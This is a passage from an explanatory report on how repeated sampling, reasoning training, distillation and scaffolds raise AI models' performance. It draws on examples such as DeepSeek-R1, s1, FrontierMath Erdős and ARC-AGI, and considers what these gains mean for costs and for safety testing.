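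When answers cannot be checked automatically, a common method is to take the most frequent one. But if the right answer appears in 1 per cent of attempts and a particular mistake in 2 per cent, more attempts make the mistake more likely to win the vote. Brown and colleagues saw this on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the best result from voting or a learned grader rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

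A learned grader can in principle pick out a rare right answer, but a large search also finds answers that the grader scores too highly. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, giving a stronger search method a larger budget made its results on easy problems worse. Some of the top-scoring solutions were padded with repetitive steps, and others had only one or two steps.

| Checker | What it wrongly accepts | What more attempts do |
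|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Solve more tasks, but with more false passes |
| Proof assistant | Almost nothing, if the statement is right | Help for as long as the model finds new proofs |
| Majority vote | Any mistake more common than the right answer | Little beyond about 100 samples |
| Learned grader | Answers with features it overrates | Help at first, then level off or do harm |

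### When sampling beats more training

Two theoretical papers from 2026 help explain these results, though both use simplified regression models instead of language models. Levi assumes a perfect checker and asks how training changes the value of further attempts. With more training data, failures fall faster with each added attempt, up to a limit set by the tasks. Levi's rule is to put compute into training until that limit is reached and into attempts afterwards. More training beyond the limit still reduces failures, but it no longer makes each further attempt more effective. A model with little training on a kind of task is therefore a poor candidate for mass sampling, which fits the Pythia models' score of zero on CodeContests.

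Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, drop the assumption of a perfect checker. With an ideal judge, the closest of k random guesses lies about 1/k from the target, so the squared error of the chosen answer falls as 1/k². If the judge's standard is too far from the truth, more samples reduce the error at first and then increase it, so there is a best number of samples. They also found such an optimum in experiments where small language models answered GSM8K questions and judged the answers. In their theory, the advantage of sampling over collecting more training data shrinks as tasks get harder, as Snell and colleagues had observed.

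### Open mathematical problems at $300 each

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Researchers can therefore test models on problems whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, introduced a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty.

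The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* is a separate, sealed-off program that compares the submitted theorem with the official statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. It should very rarely pass an incorrect proof, but the model may find a valid argument and fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the disproof relied on.

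Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, mostly on larger budgets and with varying software.

| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed budget | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 1 | Varied, up to 6 |
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
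| Total spending | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Spending per problem solved | About $10,000 | About $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much thus solved two and a half times as many problems, and the three extra solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Almost all of this money went on failed attempts. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, and the cheapest successes, one for each of the five problems, cost less than $1,600 in total. Someone who knew in advance which problems Astra was able to solve could have got all five solutions for less than 1 per cent of the full amount spent.

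The success rates were as uneven as in the four-task example. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It solved two others in one attempt out of three, and a fifth in two out of four. On 56 other problems, 172 attempts produced no solution, which suggests an average success rate below 2 per cent. More attempts would not help on any of these problems where the rate is zero, and at a rate of 1 per cent a solution would take about a hundred attempts, or $30,000 at the benchmark's budget.

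These figures don't separate the effect of making more attempts from that of making longer ones, a comparison that the UK AI Security Institute has made on other tasks. Longer attempts clearly mattered, since every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. An accounting error in the benchmark run also suggests that they help. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software calculated its costs at the rates of a model about half as expensive, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. In that run, Astra solved a third problem by disproving a conjecture from 1931 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. Raising the limit from $300 to about $550 would have increased the total cost from $20,000 to roughly $37,000 and the number of solutions from two to three. This evidence is limited, because it rests on one extra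 solution and Astra was working with a wrong figure for its remaining budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list doesn't give the compute used for those proofs, so readers can't tell from it how much of the increase came from a stronger model and how much from a larger compute budget.

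## Reasoning training added to an existing model: DeepSeek-R1 and s1

Repeated sampling does not change a model's weights. A developer can also train a finished model further, so that it makes good use of one long answer. OpenAI did this in 2024 with o1, an early reasoning model, but kept the method secret. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces charts that OpenAI published of o1's score on a hard mathematics test. The score rises with more reinforcement learning beforehand and with more inference compute on the question. Two papers from January 2025 then showed in detail how to get similar results from existing models.

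### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND approximation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

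The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and the result at the end.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. A second score rewards the required layout.
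3. The algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the average of the 16 and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive value become more likely and those with a negative value less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. When a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer only about 15 per cent of the time. The model's learning therefore depends on which questions it can already sometimes solve.

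DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek didn't use a learned grader for these questions, because over a long training run a model tends to find answers that such a grader overrates.

The scoring did not reward length, but the average answer grew steadily longer during training, into the thousands of tokens. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. On AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over the whole run. Choosing each answer by a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7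 per cent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate worked solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then fine-tuned the base model on these and 200,000 examples of other tasks. Finally, it ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and in the last 400 it also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

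| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

V3 here is the version DeepSeek released for general use. It had already received some post-training, so it starts from 39.2 per cent on AIME rather than the base model's 15.6. The gains are largest in mathematics and contest programming, where a program could quickly score answers to the training questions. R1 improved much less in software engineering, where DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning because the tests take too long to run.

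Some AIME questions may have leaked into V3's training data, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek filtered out matching text but acknowledges that it could have missed paraphrases. R1 also gained 36 points on the CNMO contest, which took place after July 2024, so leaked answers cannot explain most of the improvement in mathematics.

DeepSeek puts the cost of the added training at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 chip-hours at $2 each. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, R1 for $82,000 and the training examples for $10,000. The total excludes the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller one. The added training also took few operations compared with V3's training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken about 8 × 10²² operations, or 2.4 per cent of V3's pre-training, if every answer had run to the length limit. This estimate counts 10N operations per token and ignores attention.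 The real share was lower because most answers were shorter.

Inference compute per question rose by much more. R1 uses about as much compute per token as V3, but the mathematics solutions in R1's training data average 6,100 tokens. A solution of that length takes about ten times the inference compute of a direct 600-token answer.

### s1: a thousand examples and the word "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get the same kind of model, and used no reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that Alibaba had released four months earlier, in September 2024. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 from 50 fields,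 favouring those with long reasoning.

Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct, so Qwen probably learned a way of working more than a set of right answers. Qwen scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on the 1,000 selected examples, against 36.7 per cent after training on 1,000 picked at random. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 per cent, a difference from the selected set well within the margin of error, and took 394 chip-hours.

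The second part of the recipe, which Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, controls how long the model thinks. A reasoning model normally produces a marker when it finishes reasoning, then writes its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early. To lengthen it, the software suppresses the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after "Wait" and found the third.

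| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, stopping by itself | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, "Wait" added twice | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1, best result | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The best AIME result came at about 7,300 thinking tokens. Accuracy levels off at six additions of "Wait". Suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and very long reasoning exceeds its context window.

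AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the rise from 50 to 56.7 per cent means 17 right answers instead of 15, which is weak evidence that adding "Wait" helps. Adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice instead of "Wait" gave no gain on AIME. The evidence that the training helped is much stronger, since it raised the model's right answers on AIME from 8 to 15 and its score on the 500 questions of MATH-500 by nearly 9 points.

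s1 was also more accurate than the original Qwen model, even when Muennighoff and colleagues took a vote among up to 64 of Qwen's answers. Longer answers are not necessarily more accurate, though. When the researchers let s1 answer freely and kept only answers below a set length, accuracy was higher for the shorter limits. They suggest that an answer often becomes long because the model went wrong early and had to backtrack.

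Longer thinking also seems to help much less on questions that mainly require knowing a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases its conclusion on tests of 14 reasoning models, some with "Wait" added up to twelve times. R1's gain of only 5 points on SimpleQA is consistent with this.

### Turning long answers back into weights

Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. s1 is a small example, trained on answers from Gemini. DeepSeek did it on a larger scale, fine-tuning six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, 16 points more than s1, which is the same size but was trained on only 1,000 examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of s1 was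 trained on R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's.

Distillation uses inference compute to improve a model's weights. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10 per cent of its attempts. A developer has it make 50 attempts at each training problem, which almost always yields at least one right answer, and a checker picks it out. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the right answers. That model solves similar problems more often at the first attempt, so users no longer have to repeat the search.

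This process takes little compute. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Generating them with a model the size of R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of V3's pre-training, not counting discarded attempts. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on them for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The student can also need less compute to run than its teacher. A student with 7 billion parameters needs about a fifth of R1's compute per token. Developers can repeat the cycle, using each improved model to generate the next set of examples, which is a difficulty for laws that limit training compute.

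A model trained on answers from someone else's model doesn't need a way to check answers or a long search of its own. An old model can therefore be improved using a newer model that did not exist when the old model's developer tested it.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Muennighoff and colleagues take the second view of their result. They suppose that Qwen's pre-training data contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also calls the ability "latent in pretrained weights". DeepSeek says something similar about V3, whose pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

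*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems. It used pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. If a model had learned to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of the untrained model however many attempts both get. The trained models did better with one attempt, but in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning the untrained models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

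In one of their own experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Trained problems, 1 attempt | Trained problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
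| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success with one attempt nearly tripled on the new problems, but most of that gain came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model kept improving on the problems it had trained on but hardly improved on others, and the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues explain that the training strengthens right answers the model already produces occasionally, and the model tries fewer alternatives as a result. On AIME 2024, a Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before such training and 19 after it, all of them among the original 23.

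Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' right answers to the hardest problems they solved. The untrained model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level word problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, excluding one ambiguous case.

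Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random text would contain a solution, so saying the base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts. They used up to 1,024. Also, one right answer in 256 is of no use to someone who can't recognise it. For that person, training that makes the right answer come first does add ability, which is also why voting among the original Qwen's answers never caught up with s1.

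Yue and colleagues' training runs were also small. The one in the table had 450 steps, with 8 answers per question and up to 8,192 tokens per answer. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps, with 16 answers per question and up to 65,536 tokens per answer. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, the trained model solved somewhat more problems in 128 attempts, but still fewer than the untrained one. They leave open whether much more training would put the trained model ahead. In their programming comparison, the trained model solved one problem that the untrained model did not.

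*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can carry a model beyond what its base model can do. The order might matter because, under DeepSeek's algorithm, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems may improve the model enough that it starts to solve the harder one.

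The two views have different consequences for safety testing. If reasoning training only makes existing ability easier to reach, a tester can estimate a model's later ceiling on the day of release by sampling many answers and checking them. The Qwen model in the table solved 10 per cent of new problems with one attempt and 69 per cent with 256. A tester who saw that gap would have had reason to think cheap training could greatly raise the one-attempt rate, which did rise to 28 per cent. If the training can add new abilities, there is no such ceiling, and how far an old model can improve depends on how much more training someone will pay for.

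For short, cheap training runs on open models, the evidence favours the first view. We can infer much less from it about runs as large as those at the leading companies. Distillation gets past the ceiling in either case. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Sampling from a model at release therefore can't show what it might learn from a stronger teacher.

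### What reasoning training is worth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older kinds of post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training. Epoch AI uses this to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less compute to train.

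Epoch AI calls the figure a rough estimate from limited data and says that it varies by benchmark. R1's gains also varied. Its score doubled on AIME but rose only 5 points on SimpleQA, so no single factor can describe both. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. If answers become ten times as long, the developer has replaced one order of magnitude of training compute with one of inference compute. This exchange rate of about 1 is close to the 1.2 that Jones measured in Hex.

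A gain this large at this price was available only once, because V3 and Qwen2.5 had been released without extensive reasoning training, which left a lot of room to add it afterwards. Companies now do this training before release. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that developers were increasing the compute used for it much faster than pre-training compute, perhaps tenfold every four months. It expected that within about a year, tripling it again would cost almost as much as tripling the whole training budget. Anyone repeating the step from V3 to R1 on a current model would therefore start with a model that already has most of the cheap improvement.

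### Gains that stop at the longest training effort, and gains that continue

The remaining option is to let a reasoning model work for longer than it ever did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) distinguishes two outcomes. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during reinforcement learning. One kind of model stops improving beyond 100,000 tokens, while the other keeps improving at a million or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

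A single very long training task would spoil this definition, because it would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore measures from a point N, chosen so that 99 per cent of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He describes extrapolation beyond N with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If it stops at 20N, the ceiling is 20.
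- The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would have given. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, the slope at compute C is (actual performance − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N)).

For example, suppose a model's score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 60 at N. On that trend, it would score 80 at 100N. If it actually scores 70, its slope there is 0.5, so extra compute raises the score half as much as before.

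Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 stopped improving beyond the longest effort seen in training. He believes companies began to master extrapolation past that point only in the year before he wrote, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects improvement to continue furthest in mathematics and hacking, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. He also expects further gains from managing the context better and from having several agents work together.

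The published results for R1 and s1 fit his account of early reasoning models but can't establish it. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit in training, which suggests the old limit had been holding it back. But DeepSeek tested R1 with answers capped at 32,768 tokens, the same limit as in its first round of reinforcement learning, so the tests never went beyond the training range. s1's accuracy on AIME levelled off at about 7,300 tokens, but s1 was trained only by imitation, and the plateau is based on a handful of questions.

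Evidence about newer models has a different weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. Extrapolation would produce this result, but so would training the newer models on longer tasks. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much compute went into each training task, and as Tillman points out, people outside the companies don't know this.

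A safety tester needs that number too. If a model's gains stop at N tokens, a test that allows N tokens per attempt shows roughly what longer attempts could achieve. If the gains continue past the largest budget tested, the result holds only up to that budget, and anyone with a larger one may get more out of the same weights.

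## Prompts, tools and scaffolds around unchanged weights: the 2023 survey and ARC-AGI

Unlike reasoning training, better prompts, tools and scaffolds often don't require access to a model's weights. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such methods on a common scale. Tests on puzzles and mathematics have since compared them more directly on recent models, and some of these comparisons include prices.

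### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques they reviewed into five kinds. One example of each shows how they work:

- Tools: Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other aids. The model writes a request in the middle of its text, and the software inserts the result before the model continues.
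- Prompting: in chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives the model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, and the model reasons in the same way about the new question.
- Scaffolding: Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) explores a programming task as a tree of possible solutions. The model proposes five continuations at a time, tests its code and comments on what went wrong, and the scaffold extends the most promising branches.
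- Choosing among solutions: in a method called verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to predict whether a solution is right, picks one.
- Data generation: a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter runs the solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those that work.

| Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use | Weights changed? |
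|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged | Yes |
| Chain of thought | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 times | No |
| LATS | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times | No |
| Verification | Over 26 on mathematics word problems | 0.05% | 200 times | Only in the copy that grades |
| Self-written puzzles | Over 22 in programming | 0.04% | Unchanged | Yes |

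The survey is only partly about unchanged weights, because 11 of the 16 entries in its summary table involve some fine-tuning. Most of these 11 add little or nothing to the compute needed per use. The prompts and scaffolds with a compute estimate all multiplied the compute per use by at least five. Davidson and colleagues reviewed three kinds of scaffold but found enough data to estimate a gain only for LATS, and that estimate depends on outside guesses about the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

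A method that multiplies the compute a small model uses may still take little compared with running a large one. With chain-of-thought prompting, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better on two sets of word problems than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. By the 2N approximation, writing ten times as many tokens with the smaller model takes only about 15 per cent more compute than a direct answer from the larger one. With verification, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model beat the 175-billion-parameter one, but making and grading 100 solutions took about seven times as much compute as one answer from the larger model.

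### Why the 2023 estimates do not carry over between tasks

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without it, ideally from the same family. The ratio between the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. In the verification example, the larger GPT-3 model took about 26 times as much compute to train as the smaller one, so the gain was at least 26. If a benchmark had several such pairs, they usually kept the one with the highest gain.

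Where the survey found no suitable pair, it fitted a line to the scores of plain models and extended it. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, this method gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics when fine-tuning was combined with majority voting over the model's answers. The survey considers some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high.

The typical gain was between 5 and 30, but only on tests relevant to the method. Toolformer did not significantly improve at translation, even with a translation system available. The estimate for chain of thought also depended on the models used. PaLM's largest version had seen too little training data for its size, which made extra training look less useful than it was and inflated the gain. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with different models and eight other tests. The gain was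 between 1.2 and 2 on seven of these tests, compared with 9 in the original estimate. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation produced no meaningful figure.

The gains from different enhancements probably overlap, as with the techniques Villalobos and Atkinson compared. Davidson and colleagues could not estimate the overlap because hardly any published work had tested enhancements both alone and in combination.

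A later project for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, tried to turn the survey into a forecast. It estimated how fast compute-equivalent gains were growing, to help assess the risk from models whose weights are public, stolen or leaked. The project treated gains on very different tasks as gains on one average task, and its forecast depended on how well separate enhancements combine, which nobody had measured. The researchers described their results as very rough and partly guesswork. They concluded that the existing data was insufficient and called for experiments on combined enhancements and direct tests of dangerous capabilities. Their trend is therefore a weak basis for predicting how much any particular model will improve.

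### Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a more direct comparison. ARC Prize, the non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run them, tests single models and selected scaffolds on the same hidden tasks and publishes the cost of each run. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with at most two attempts. At least two people have solved each task.

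Companies and independent developers built many scaffolds for these puzzles in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a program for one task, the defining theme of the year. The independent researcher Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, took a different approach, based on separate attempts and a careful choice between them. He used three models that anyone could pay to use: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (11 December). The system works in three steps:

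1. The models make up to 29 separate attempts. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Gemini seven and Opus one. Eight attempts work from the grids as text, ten from a picture of them, and eleven by writing a program. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest.
2. Three further runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks the two answers most likely to be right. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.
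3. The software gives two points to each judge's first choice and one to the second, then submits the two answers with the most points.

The system uses judges because the most common answer on the hardest tasks is often wrong, a weakness that also limited majority voting in mathematics. On the public tasks, the judges took 13 per cent of the total cost and solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have. This gain is about 4 percentage points, so most of the system's advantage probably came from making many different attempts.

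ARC Prize announced the result on the hidden tasks on 3 February 2026. Land lists it with the other leading entries at the time:

| System | Score on hidden tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high setting | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's scaffold on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
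| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land lists the 54.0 per cent as Gemini 3 Pro's own score in his summary, but in his full table he attributes it to a scaffold from the company Poetiq.

Land's system, which relies mainly on GPT-5.2, scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone, at about 20 times the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's own more expensive version, scored only 1.3 points higher, at eight times the cost. Extra spending was therefore much more effective on the scaffold than on GPT-5.2 Pro. An evaluator who had tested only the settings OpenAI sold could have concluded that GPT-5.2 had almost reached its limit on these puzzles.

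The cost ratio may be too high. Land's own run on the public tasks scored 76.1 per cent at $19.69 a task, about half the official cost, even though 84 per cent of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed. He suspects that failures and retries made the official run more expensive. Data-protection settings also prevented the models from running and correcting their code in the official run, so its score of 72.9 per cent may understate what the full system can do. Overfitting seems to have played only a small part, since the system scored just 3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones Land used to tune it.

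The official run cost $38.99 for each of 120 tasks, or about $4,700 in total. A single researcher with no access to the weights could therefore greatly improve the best models on the market.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces single puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. Because the scaffold sends the model a new request for each action, the result depends heavily on which parts of its earlier work remain in the model's context.

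OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the low scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol model partly to ARC Prize's scaffold, or harness. After every action, this software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn and gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

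OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize soon found a similar effect in its own tests.

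ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. On 3 September 2026, Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both results for OpenAI's newest model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

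| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best run with the adapter scored 37 points higher than the best run without it and cost 28 per cent less. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The adapter mostly removed repeated work. This gain can't be expressed as an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because the better result took less inference.

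The adapter also made the effort setting almost irrelevant. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent depending on the setting, probably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning needs more reasoning to reconstruct the game. With the adapter, it scored above 96 per cent at every setting. Testing Astra only with the Standard harness would have shown that more reasoning helps, but not that a change in memory helps far more.

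### Which score describes the model

OpenAI launched Astra with the claim that it had saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that this is the score of an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, had compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

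ARC Prize publishes both scores and uses the Standard harness to compare companies. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, but does not claim that Astra is one. Chollet had already suggested a rule for the adapter when OpenAI published its results for Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer if the tester reports them and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less fair.

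The website Noqta recounts an ARC Prize test that shows the practical reason for this rule. With a harness designed around particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and zero on another. A scaffold like that contains part of the solution, so its score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other tasks. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, have no knowledge of the games built in.

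The 62.7 per cent score is better for ranking models, but the 99.9 per cent score is more relevant for judging risk, because any developer with access to Astra could switch on the same documented features. Neither score measures the weights alone, since a test on long tasks always measures a model together with some scaffold. The Standard harness also gives the model a memory through its notes, and a model with no record of earlier turns could hardly play at all.

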